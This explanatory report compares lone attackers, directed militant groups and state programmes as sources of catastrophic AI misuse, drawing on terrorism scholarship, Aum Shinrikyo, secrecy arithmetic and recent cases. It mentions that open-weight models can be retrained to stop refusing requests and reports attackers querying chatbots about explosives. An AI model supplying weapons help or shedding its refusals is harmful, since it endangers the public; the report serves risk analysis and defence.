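# Lone individuals, directed groups and state programmes: which kind of malicious actor poses the greatest AI misuse risk

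## The three kinds of actor and the dispute over which matters most

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. It is catastrophic when it contributes to mass deaths or to damage on a national scale. Researchers and AI companies worry chiefly about catastrophic misuse through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They agree much less about who would use AI in these ways. A person working alone, a militant organisation with commanders and a government laboratory could all ask an AI model the same question, but they would use the answer very differently.

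### Who decides, who pays, who teaches, who commands

Four questions separate the actors.

| | Self-recruited individual | Directed group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the attack? | The person, or a pair or small cell | Leaders of a non-state organisation, or the body above it | A government |
| Who pays? | The attackers themselves | The organisation, its parent body or a sponsor | The state budget |
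| Who supplies the skill? | The attackers, from schooling, work or self-teaching | Experienced members and outside trainers | Salaried staff |
| Who gives orders? | Nobody outside the cell | A chain of command | Officials, under the state's legal protection |

A self-recruited individual, acting alone, stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the cost of the attack at 75 dollars at most.

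The factions of Boko Haram, the insurgency in north-east Nigeria, are directed groups. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members in 2025 and 2026. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, former commanders told her that foreign Islamic State operatives had brought one faction laptops and paid subscriptions and taught its fighters to use AI.

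Iran's cyber and intelligence services are an example of a state programme. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their influence operations aimed at opinion in the United States and Iranian-linked cyber activity against infrastructure and regional rivals.

Some actors do not fit neatly into one of the three kinds. A criminal collective may have five members, rented servers and a leader nobody appointed, but no sponsor or cause, and it can look like a small cell one month and a business the next. State proxies fall between directed groups and state programmes. Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia with close ties to Iran, counts as a directed group because it has its own commanders, but a government may be behind a given plot. Insiders are also hard to classify. Zhang sketches a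 radicalised microbiologist who works alone, with no direction and almost no money, but whose training and laboratory equipment come from a university.

Two scales that Zhang takes from earlier research on lone attackers help with such cases. The first measures how much direct help the attacker gets from others, and the second measures how independently the attacker makes decisions. The microbiologist is only partly alone on the first scale but fully independent on the second. This difference matters for the safeguards that AI companies build, because an employer can notice things that an AI provider cannot.

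### What AI can add, and who can see it

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to a model and a comparable group only ordinary tools, then comparing their results on the same tasks. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley in which novices worked on biosecurity knowledge questions. Those with access to leading models from the previous year were about four times more accurate than those with only internet search. Because the trial tested novices on knowledge questions, it provides little evidence about uplift for an experienced chemist, and even less about uplift for anyone doing laboratory work.

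Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to the risk an actor already posed. It can rank actors differently from uplift. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, and a trained team's chance from 1,000 in 10,000 to 1,200 in 10,000. The novice's chance has quadrupled while the team's has grown by only a fifth, but the model has added 3 chances in 10,000 for the novice and 200 for the team. If there are a hundred such novices for every such team, the novices' combined increase is 300, which is larger than the team's. Any claim about AI and risk therefore depends on which actor the calculation starts from. Zhang objects that developers often don't state which actor they used, so two companies can appear to measure the same risk while working from different baselines.

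How much anyone can do about the risk depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can refuse them, log them, tighten its filters or close the user's account. An open-weight model's developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot see them do this or recall the copies.

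Open-weight models are common, and the best of them are capable. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, although most are far from the frontier. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model came within 1.2 percentage points of its best closed model on one of the company's own tests, which covered troubleshooting and practical know-how in biology.

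### Sageman against Hoffman

In 2008, before these AI models existed, two of the most cited American scholars of terrorism disagreed over which kind of actor matters most.

In *Leaderless Jihad*, Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA case officer, argued that the main danger to the West no longer came from al-Qaeda's commanders but from "bunches of guys". The Hudson Institute later described these as small groups of radicals who planned attacks without guidance from any broader organisation. They were often already friends, and they taught themselves from the internet. Al-Qaeda gave them an ideology but no instructions.

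Bruce Hoffman of Georgetown University attacked the book in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that al-Qaeda's leadership had regrouped in Pakistan and was directing operations again. Picarelli's *The Future of Terrorism*, a 2009 article for the US National Institute of Justice, describes the kind of organisation Hoffman had in mind. Leaders and the best-trained cells stay in a safe haven, while support cells in the target country send them information and money and give practical help. The attackers enter, strike and leave, and the leaders keep control throughout. Hoffman's main examples were the London bombings of July 2005 and the plot, foiled in August 2006, to blow up airliners over the Atlantic. He said evidence had kept emerging that both were directed from the top.

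Sageman replied that Hoffman's review had misrepresented him as claiming that informal groups were the entire threat and that al-Qaeda no longer existed as an organisation. He quoted his own book, which said that al-Qaeda's core was "of course not dead", that its surviving leaders were still plotting, and that governments should capture or eliminate them. The self-starters were "the main -- but not the entire -- threat to the West". He also denied studying terrorists as isolated individuals, since the bunches of guys he studied were groups. Hoffman responded in the same issue by pointing to the book's first paragraph, which says that the threat has evolved from masterminds issuing commands to "a multitude of informal local groups". He added that readers could not check the evidence because this book, unlike Sageman's previous one, had no appendix naming its subjects.

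Sageman was right to reject the narrow charge that he thought al-Qaeda was finished, because someone who believed that could not have written the passages he quoted. But Hoffman could still reasonably take the opening paragraph as the thesis.

Sageman and Hoffman disagreed less than the insults suggested. *Smackdown! Sageman vs. Hoffman*, a June 2008 post on the specialist blog Jihadica, noted that both men accepted that there were home-grown groups with no operational tie to al-Qaeda, and that both believed al-Qaeda's leaders were alive and active in Pakistan's border region. They differed over how strong those leaders were and whether they had working links abroad. Jihadica concluded that Sageman had described 2004 well, when al-Qaeda's core was on the run, but that by 2008 the local groups were themselves reaching out to the leadership.

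A label such as "self-recruited" may describe only the opening months of a plot. Bryant Neal Vinas, an American convert, recruited himself and then joined an organisation. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, recounts that Vinas reportedly came to Islam through al-Qaeda videos, began to attend a mosque that extremists frequented and then travelled to Pakistan, where a friend helped him contact al-Qaeda.

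Tucker also tested Sageman's claim that the internet had transformed how terrorists interact. Only one of Sageman's six cases, a German bomb plot, involved people who first met online. Sageman had also noted that bombs built from website instructions alone had failed to explode or had done little damage. Part of the reason is that written instructions do not convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. This is also a problem for claims that AI will make organisations unnecessary, although an AI model, unlike a web page, can answer follow-up questions.

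The dispute had consequences for public spending. Picarelli reasoned that if radicals train abroad under al-Qaeda's direction, police do best to track them through intelligence sharing between agencies, but if they form in local communities, community outreach is the better investment. He noted that both scholars valued outreach, and that a 2005 study for the Institute had found evidence for both models of organisation. The New York Times article *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism* (2008) described the stakes for larger budgets. A threat run by al-Qaeda's leaders abroad favoured the CIA, the State Department, the military and the investigators of terrorist finance, so officials had their own reasons to prefer one scholar to the other.

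### The same choice for AI developers

AI companies now make a version of this choice, often without announcing it. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' safety policies, as of April 2026, for every description of a dangerous user. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" for CBRN weapons. Anthropic describes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and, for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN and "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe a dangerous user. Such descriptions help define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards.

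Developers have limited staff, so they have to choose which actors to prioritise. A developer worried about novices will test its model with undergraduates and train it to refuse the questions beginners ask. One worried about trained groups has to test with experts and look for several accounts that serve one purpose over weeks or months. Refusals are less effective against governments, which can employ their own scientists and may be able to build or steal a model, so a developer worried about them spends its money on guarding the model's weights.

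### Most frequent, most lethal, most changed by AI

"Greatest risk" can mean three things, and people who disagree about the ranking are sometimes answering different questions.

The evidence on frequency favours Sageman's side. CSIS judges that the most persistent threat in the United States often comes from radicalised individuals or small cells, many of them well connected online but with no formal organisation. They mostly use old methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks worldwide in the last decade, according to the same CSIS brief, and few attacks of that sort come close to being catastrophic.

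The record of deaths suggests that organisations pose the greatest risk. A review in the *Middle East Quarterly*, *Leaderless Jihad* (2009), compared the self-organised plots in Fort Dix and Miami with plots in which al-Qaeda's leadership had organised the attack or trained the attackers, and found the home-grown plots marked by incompetence. Even the summary of Sageman's position reproduced by his publisher, Penn Press, calls the self-radicalised "largely incapable of carrying out major attacks". Boko Haram's insurgency, by contrast, has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years, according to Premium Times. Governments have greater means than any militia, but CSIS expects state sponsors to prefer deniable and limited operations because they fear war with a stronger enemy.

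The sources disagree most sharply about which kind of actor AI changes most. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on sabotage of AI systems, warns that AI tools could let large numbers of moderately skilled attackers pose cyber threats that once required a state's resources. CSIS expects only a modest gain in competence among low-level actors, because AI does not replace the trust, money and experience that an advanced operation needs. Juelich's interviews suggest that directed groups may gain as well. In an AFP interview carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* in July 2026, she said that the Nigerian factions had "institutionalised" AI in dedicated units. Former members believed the tools made those units more effective, but her study cannot establish whether they did.

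The evidence on state programmes is thinner still. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out its model Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show how much the model would help a government.

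## What an organisation supplies and what it costs in secrecy

An organisation gives an attacker things that one person rarely has, but anyone who helps provide them could give the plot away. Whether the help outweighs the risk of exposure depends on the weapon.

### Six things an attacker needs

Zhang breaks an attacker's capacity into six attributes and divides each into four or five levels, so that AI developers can describe attackers in shared terms.

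Technical sophistication is skill with AI models themselves. The least skilled users type requests into a commercial chatbot. More skilled users run models on their own machines, build software around them and eventually alter the weights. An individual can learn much of this alone, since universities and online schools teach it openly. A state hires engineers, while a directed group can recruit someone who already has the skills or receive instructors from a parent body, as former Boko Haram commanders say happened to them.

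Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about biology, chemistry, nuclear materials or hacking before asking an AI model anything. Individuals have only their own schooling and work experience. Groups can recruit graduates, train members or borrow specialists from allies, while states can educate scientists and employ them for whole careers. Zhang takes three categories of people from *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. Novices have a general education, sub-experts know advanced theory but have no practical experience of weapons work, and experts have both the theory and the experience. A recruit with a doctorate may therefore still be a sub-expert.

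Organisational capacity depends on how many people take part and how they divide the work. The lowest level on Zhang's scale is a single person or a group of up to four who do everything themselves. Groups of 12 to 30 have defined roles, and those of 30 to 100 have a central command and can recover from failures. Organisations with more than 100 members can keep their knowledge when individuals leave and run several projects at once. Self-recruited individuals stay at the bottom of this scale by definition. A directed group can move up by recruiting or by drawing on its parent body, and a government can start near the top by reassigning staff.

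Operational infrastructure means the equipment and facilities that the attacker can already use. Zhang separates access from control. A university researcher can use a laboratory until the university withdraws permission, but a group that owns its laboratory cannot lose access that way. Individuals depend on what the public can buy or what an employer lets them use. Groups can acquire property or use a sponsor's. Large specialised facilities with steady supplies are mostly available only to states.

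Spending on terrorism varies enormously. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than 50,000 dollars in 2026 prices. The September 11 attacks cost about 900,000 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about 69 million dollars on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Savings and wages would have covered many of the European plots, but a programme on Aum's scale usually takes the income of a large organisation or a government. Zhang warns that data on the most expensive operations are sparse.

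The last attribute is the time horizon, including time to prepare. In the 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates that Zhang examines, planning took 20 days or less in a quarter of cases and 286 days or more in another quarter, and it ended within three years in almost all of them. An individual can prepare for as long as their money and resolve last. A group can replace people who drop out, and a state can keep a programme going for decades, as the Soviet Union did. Extra time lets an attacker learn from mistakes, but it also gives the police longer to notice the plot.

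### Why mass-casualty weapons have needed teams

To use a weapon that could kill thousands of people, attackers have to obtain the material, produce the weapon and deliver it without harming themselves. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, notes that weapons intended to cause more harm are generally more sophisticated and harder to acquire. Few people are good at all these jobs, so programmes have divided the work among specialists.

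Documents can only partly replace these specialists, because much of what they know is tacit. Zhang divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what an expert could write down but has not. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a practised technician's touch. Communal knowledge exists in the shared habits of people who work together. Of the three, a manual or an AI model can most plausibly supply weak tacit knowledge.

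Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and studied archives. She concluded that the work was slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieved what its sponsors expected, however much they invested. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a team has to test repeatedly and find out why tests fail. The people who ran the last test have to be able to tell the people planning the next one what went wrong.

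Hiring a team did not guarantee success. In an earlier journal article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that management, the organisation of work and the social environment could advance a programme or hold it back. These factors constrained small programmes, such as South Africa's and Aum's, as well as large ones. A *Book review* of her later work adds that a project's successive phases need close integration, and that staff need incentives and chances to learn from each other. This is especially hard to achieve in covert programmes, because secrecy stops people from sharing what they know.

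A scientist working alone avoids some of the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, such as rival departments and managers who ignore bad news. But that scientist must have every skill that a team would divide among its members, and has no colleague to spot errors.

Harmouch (2026), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, is more worried. She argues that the technical barriers that once confined weapons of mass destruction to states are eroding, and that terrorists now operate in a far more permissive environment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new technology removes these barriers. According to George Mason University (2024), she holds that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI can help with a failed experiment as an experienced colleague would.

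### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had most of what an organisation can supply, and its biological programme still failed. Much of what outsiders know about that programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The team interviewed senior cult members, some of them on death row.

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded in the mid-1980s. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the interview project, puts the cult's membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The cult controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It had no foreign sponsor, but the people who carried out its attacks took money and orders from its leadership,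 so it was closer to a directed group than to a self-recruited cell.

The cult's violence began with a cover-up, when a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in late 1988 and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave the cult, and later murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle personally committed most of the serious crimes. Ordinary members staffed weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for.

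In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Bleek identifies this humiliation as the likely trigger for the cult's shift from planning to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Asahara ordered his followers to acquire a biological toxin, and that same year they released large amounts of what they had made near American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, even though mice exposed to it had shown no ill effects. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice the releases.

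The need for secrecy then interrupted the work. In autumn 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there, but Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They restarted the biological programme in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim, this time with anthrax. The 1993 releases caused no known human casualties. Neighbours complained about the smell from one, and police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

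The cult's management made a difficult task harder. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology, but was not a microbiologist and lacked practical experience with bacteria. Aum would not order from legitimate collections for fear that police could trace the purchase. It moved to large-scale production before anyone had shown that the product worked. Meanwhile, members visited an archive in Serbia to look for designs for an earthquake machine and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. After repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

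Aum did better with chemical weapons, which it developed in parallel. It killed and injured people with sarin several times, most famously in the Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries, while NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, gives 12 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries. Police arrested Asahara and other key members after the attack.

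Researchers disagree about how reassuring the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the cult failed despite its resources, dedicated staff and motivation, and infers that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people have claimed. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and thinks other groups might be less inept.

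Bad management cannot be the whole reason why the biological programme failed, because the chemical programme had the same leader and the same need for secrecy, yet it produced a working weapon. Danzig's explanation, quoted in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), is that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can rely more on written instructions. Still, this is only one very unusual organisation, and even its chemical weapons killed far fewer people than Asahara wanted.

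### Why leaders keep records

A group that divides its work has to manage the people who do it. Jacob Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* analyses this problem with agency theory, which deals with what happens when one person acts on another's behalf. Leaders cannot watch every member, and some members pocket money or attack targets that the leaders would have left alone. Leaders therefore ask for accounts to prevent theft, and send instructions and expect reports back to control the violence. Police can intercept or seize each message or receipt. Irregular Warfare Podcast's *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, with Shapiro as a guest, describes this as a trade-off between maintaining security and exercising command and control.

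Al-Qaeda in Iraq had memos, organisation charts and personnel forms, much like an ordinary business. According to Boing Boing's (2013) summary of an article by Shapiro, successful leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda kept detailed records of who was paid, what members were planning and how they spent money. The capture of a leader could therefore bring down the organisation. Leaders accepted this risk because it seemed better than having attacks that overlapped or undermined each other and spending that nobody controlled.

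Members of Aum's inner circle had committed crimes together, which made it hard for any of them to leave or talk and so partly substituted for secrecy paperwork. But outsiders could not join the circle, so Aum was unlikely to find a microbiologist within it.

A person acting alone has nobody to supervise and doesn't need to keep accounts. A government programme must keep extensive accounts, but the government's own police will not raid its offices to seize them. Defectors and foreign intelligence services can still expose its secrets, though exposure is less likely to lead to the arrest of the whole staff.

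### The arithmetic of secrecy

A plot's chance of staying secret falls quickly as more people learn of it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, whether by talking, making a mistake or attracting police attention, and that these chances are independent of one another. The probability that none of *n* people exposes the plot is then 0.95^*n*. The table also includes a more disciplined group, in which each person's chance is 1 percent.

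| People who know | Stays secret at 5% risk each | Stays secret at 1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

At 5 percent, a plot with 14 members is more likely to come out than to stay secret. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and comparing the columns shows how much the risk of exposure depends on it.

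If each member has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, a team of 20 must be about 2.7 times as likely as one person to succeed when nobody exposes it, just to offset the added risk of exposure. A team of 50 must be about 12 times as likely. Having 20 participants adds too little to a stabbing's chance of success to justify that risk. But if one person has almost no chance of making a mass-casualty weapon, a team may be able to achieve even a twelvefold improvement. AI could change the balance by doing the work of some members. Cutting a team from 20 to 10 would raise its chance of staying secret from 36 to 60 percent.

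In real plots, the members' risks of exposure are not independent, because members of the same group face the same police. This often helps the plotters. Suppose half of all groups operate where the police never expose anyone, and the other half operate where each member has a 10 percent chance of being exposed. The average risk per member is still 5 percent, but a group of 20 now has a 56 percent chance of staying secret instead of 36 percent, because every group in the first half stays secret.

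The risk for each person probably rises above 5 percent as a group grows, because members have more people to talk to. Twenty people form 190 possible pairs and fifty form 1,225. Leaders can reduce this danger by dividing the group into compartments whose members know nothing of the other compartments, but this also makes it harder for members to share what they learn, which a technical programme needs them to do.

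Aum shows that a group's size can be a poor predictor of exposure. The formula would have given a group with thousands of members practically no chance of secrecy, but most of Aum's members did not know about the weapons. Even if only a dozen insiders knew, and each had a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot each year, the chance of keeping it secret for five years would be only 5 percent. Aum nevertheless kept going from 1990 until 1995. Shared guilt probably kept its insiders quiet. A leak also stops a plot only if somebody understands it and acts, and the police missed the warnings they had.

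### Which organisations seek these weapons

Aum is one case, but *Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) used open sources to study which of many terrorist organisations pursued CBRN weapons. Organisations with alliances were more likely to pursue them, as were those based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong ties to the world economy. A religious ideology made no significant difference. START's summary of the study adds that larger organisations were more likely to pursue them and inexperienced ones less likely.

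A later project followed insurgent organisations year by year. *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015) covers organisations that fought a government in a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year between 1998 and 2012. The researchers combined this list with databases of terrorist attacks and of CBRN plots. Asal's slide presentation of the results, *Identifying the Factors That Make Violent Organizations More Likely To Behave the Way They Do*, lists 23 organisations that had threatened, plotted or carried out CBRN attacks. Eight of them, including Hamas, the Taliban and the Tamil Tigers, had used such weapons at least once. The organisations most likely to pursue CBRN weapons killed many people, had many allies and were based in wealthy countries.

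*Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) did not replicate the finding about size. It analysed 140 insurgent organisations over the same years and found no significant effect of size or age. The article appears to count the 2012 study as agreeing on this, which is hard to reconcile with START's summary. The number of people an organisation had killed also made no significant difference, contrary to the 2015 result. Alliances still mattered, and moving from the fewest allies to the most raised the estimated probability of CBRN activity by about 25 percentage points. Having a state sponsor added less than one point, and in only one of the two models.

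Allies can pass on materials, skills and the idea that such weapons are acceptable. The 2012 study suggested that state sponsors may instead restrain the groups they support, particularly over CBRN weapons. An organisation's outside connections may therefore reveal more about its intentions than its size does.

In the 2023 article, an organisation with no allies that had not attacked a cultural site had less than a 1 percent probability of CBRN activity in the following year. For an organisation with more than ten allies that had attacked a cultural site, the estimate was nearly 50 percent. The researchers think that CBRN attacks and attacks on cultural sites both appeal to groups that want to shock people by breaking taboos. But only eight organisations in the data had attacked cultural sites, so different decisions by a few groups could have changed the estimate considerably.

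These studies measure interest in the weapons better than they measure danger. START reported that the factors behind an organisation's pursuit of a weapon in the 2015 study did not necessarily relate to its ability to acquire one. Most recorded incidents are also small. NDU Press cites more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use CBRN weapons, and finds only three that come close to a mass-casualty attack. In all three, either the perpetrators' intentions or the number of victims is in doubt.

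The insurgent data also cover neither individuals nor Aum, the actors at the centre of the dispute over lone attackers. Aum's attacks ended three years before the data begin. *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism* used a different database that included individuals, and found that being an individual was among the strongest predictors of pursuit. It also found that an Islamic ideology predicted pursuit, whereas the group studies had found no effect of religion. The finding about individuals doesn't suggest that they are better at making the weapons, because an individual who tries to obtain a poison counts as a case of pursuit, just as Aum's multimillion-dollar programme would.

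## Self-recruited individuals

One argument for ranking self-recruited individuals as the greatest risk is that they could vastly outnumber militant organisations and governments, and that nobody can order them to stop. Even if almost everyone would refuse to commit mass murder, the few willing to commit it might be enough if one person could do it alone.

### A few people in several billion

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, representing inventions that are helpful or have mixed effects. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. As an example, Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear explosion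 from everyday materials. Treaties between governments could not have contained such a weapon, because millions of people could have built one at home.

Bostrom argued that an easy weapon of this kind would be ruinous because of three features of the present world. Governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States have no reliable way to solve global problems together. Human motives vary so much that some people, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm.

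Threats do little to deter self-recruited individuals. A government fears retaliation, and the leaders of a militant group can lose territory, income and supporters, but someone who expects to die in the attack has none of these to protect. A lone attacker also has no commander who might cancel the operation and no sponsor who might cut off the money.

Many individuals tell others about their plans, which makes secrecy less of an advantage. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in almost two-thirds of cases the attacker had told family or friends what they intended to do. An AI provider may also see signs that someone is planning an attack, but OpenAI decided not to report the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

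The argument from numbers can be written as a formula. If a share *m* of a population of *N* people want to cause mass deaths, and a share *c* of those people could do it, the expected number who are both willing and able is *N* × *m* × *c*. If such people are rare and unconnected, the probability that at least one exists is about 1 − e^(−*Nmc*).

Suppose that one in a million of the world's roughly five billion adults, or 5,000 people, is willing and that one adult in 10,000 is able. If the willing are as able as everyone else, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.5, and the probability that at least one exists is 39 percent. The rows of the table vary how able the willing are compared with other people, and the columns vary how much AI raises their ability.

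| Ability of the willing, compared with other adults | Without AI | AI raises it 1.4-fold | AI raises it fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as likely to be able | 5% | 7% | 18% |
| Equally likely | 39% | 50% | 86% |
| Ten times as likely | 99% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

All the inputs are invented, and a person who is willing and able may still never act. The multipliers of 1.4 and 4 match results from two trials of AI assistance, but both trials tested much narrower tasks than carrying out an attack. Even so, the table suggests that the argument is weakest on whether the people with the motive also have the competence, because this can matter more than a fourfold improvement from AI.

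### Whether the willing are able

Anyone can make Bostrom's imaginary weapon, but making a real weapon of mass destruction takes skill. The argument from numbers must therefore also assume that some people have both the motive and the skill.

The combination of advanced laboratory skill and intent to kill is probably rare. Learning to do advanced laboratory work takes years of steady effort among colleagues and leaves people with careers to lose. Someone in the kind of crisis that precedes many lone attacks is unlikely to start and finish a doctorate in microbiology. People who want to kill can also use a gun or a vehicle.

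But a person can acquire the skill first and the motive later, as Zhang's radicalised microbiologist does. Technical education is not always a sign of moderation, either. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists from the Muslim world, although many of those engineers belonged to organisations.

Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", was a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial society. He worked alone for 17 years before his arrest in 1996, and his bombs killed three people and injured 23. His motive was close to the one Bostrom describes, and he had far more general ability than most people, but his knowledge of mathematics did not give him the means to kill on a large scale.

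AI could weaken the argument's premise that willing individuals must also be experts. If a model can supply the competence they lack, the 5,000 willing people in the example matter more than the handful who happened to train as biologists.

### Lone actors and unconventional weapons before AI

In *An Army of One* (2014), Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson noted that researchers had written extensively about lone actors and about CBRN weapons, but very little about the two together. They examined this overlap using newly collected data on individuals and autonomous cells that had pursued such weapons. Individuals have usually sought a poison that could harm a few people, and none has caused deaths on the scale that Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted.

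Two later cases are typical of the more serious attempts. In 2013 James Everett Dutschke, a martial arts instructor in Mississippi, posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama, a senator and a local judge. Nobody died. In 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne who had made ricin in his flat and planned to use it in a bomb. An intelligence service had noticed his online purchases.

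In the deadliest case, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist. The Justice Department later cleared him and gave him a settlement worth about 5.8 million dollars.

The FBI then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the US Army's Fort Detrick laboratory. Genetic tests linked the spores in the letters to a flask in his charge, and he had worked alone in the laboratory at unusual hours shortly before the letters went out. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and said he had acted alone.

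No court tested this conclusion. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and that the genetic link was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. Other people had access to the flask, and several of Ivins's colleagues doubted he could have produced so much powder unnoticed. Also in 2011, government lawyers defending a civil suit wrote that his laboratory lacked the equipment to make the powder, then amended the filing.

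If the FBI was right, one self-directed person carried out a biological attack with a dangerous agent, but only after a government had trained him, employed him and given him the material. The five deaths are a poor measure of what he could have done, because some of the letters told the recipients to take an antibiotic. An expert like him would need little help from AI, so the case supports concern about insiders much more than concern about the far larger number of people without training, on whom the argument from numbers depends.

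### Attackers who used chatbots

Since 2025, police have repeatedly found that people planning attacks consulted AI chatbots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, gathered such cases in *Tell me how to make a bomb: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova published on 28 October 2026. They looked for terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI had an operational role, and excluded its use for propaganda.

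They found 12 plots involving 15 people, with at least 11 of the plots from 2025 or later. At least nine of the plots must therefore have involved only one person each. These numbers do not establish that the plotters acted without direction, but they seem to fit Sageman's side of the old dispute much better than Hoffman's. All 12 plots involved conventional violence rather than chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

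Two American cases from 2025 show what attackers ask AI for. On New Year's Day, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that then exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, slightly injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT for information about explosives and ammunition. In May, Guy Edward Bartkus died when he detonated a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and they charged another man with supplying materials to him. Livelsberger had military training and Bartkus allegedly had a human supplier, so AI was at most one of several sources of help.

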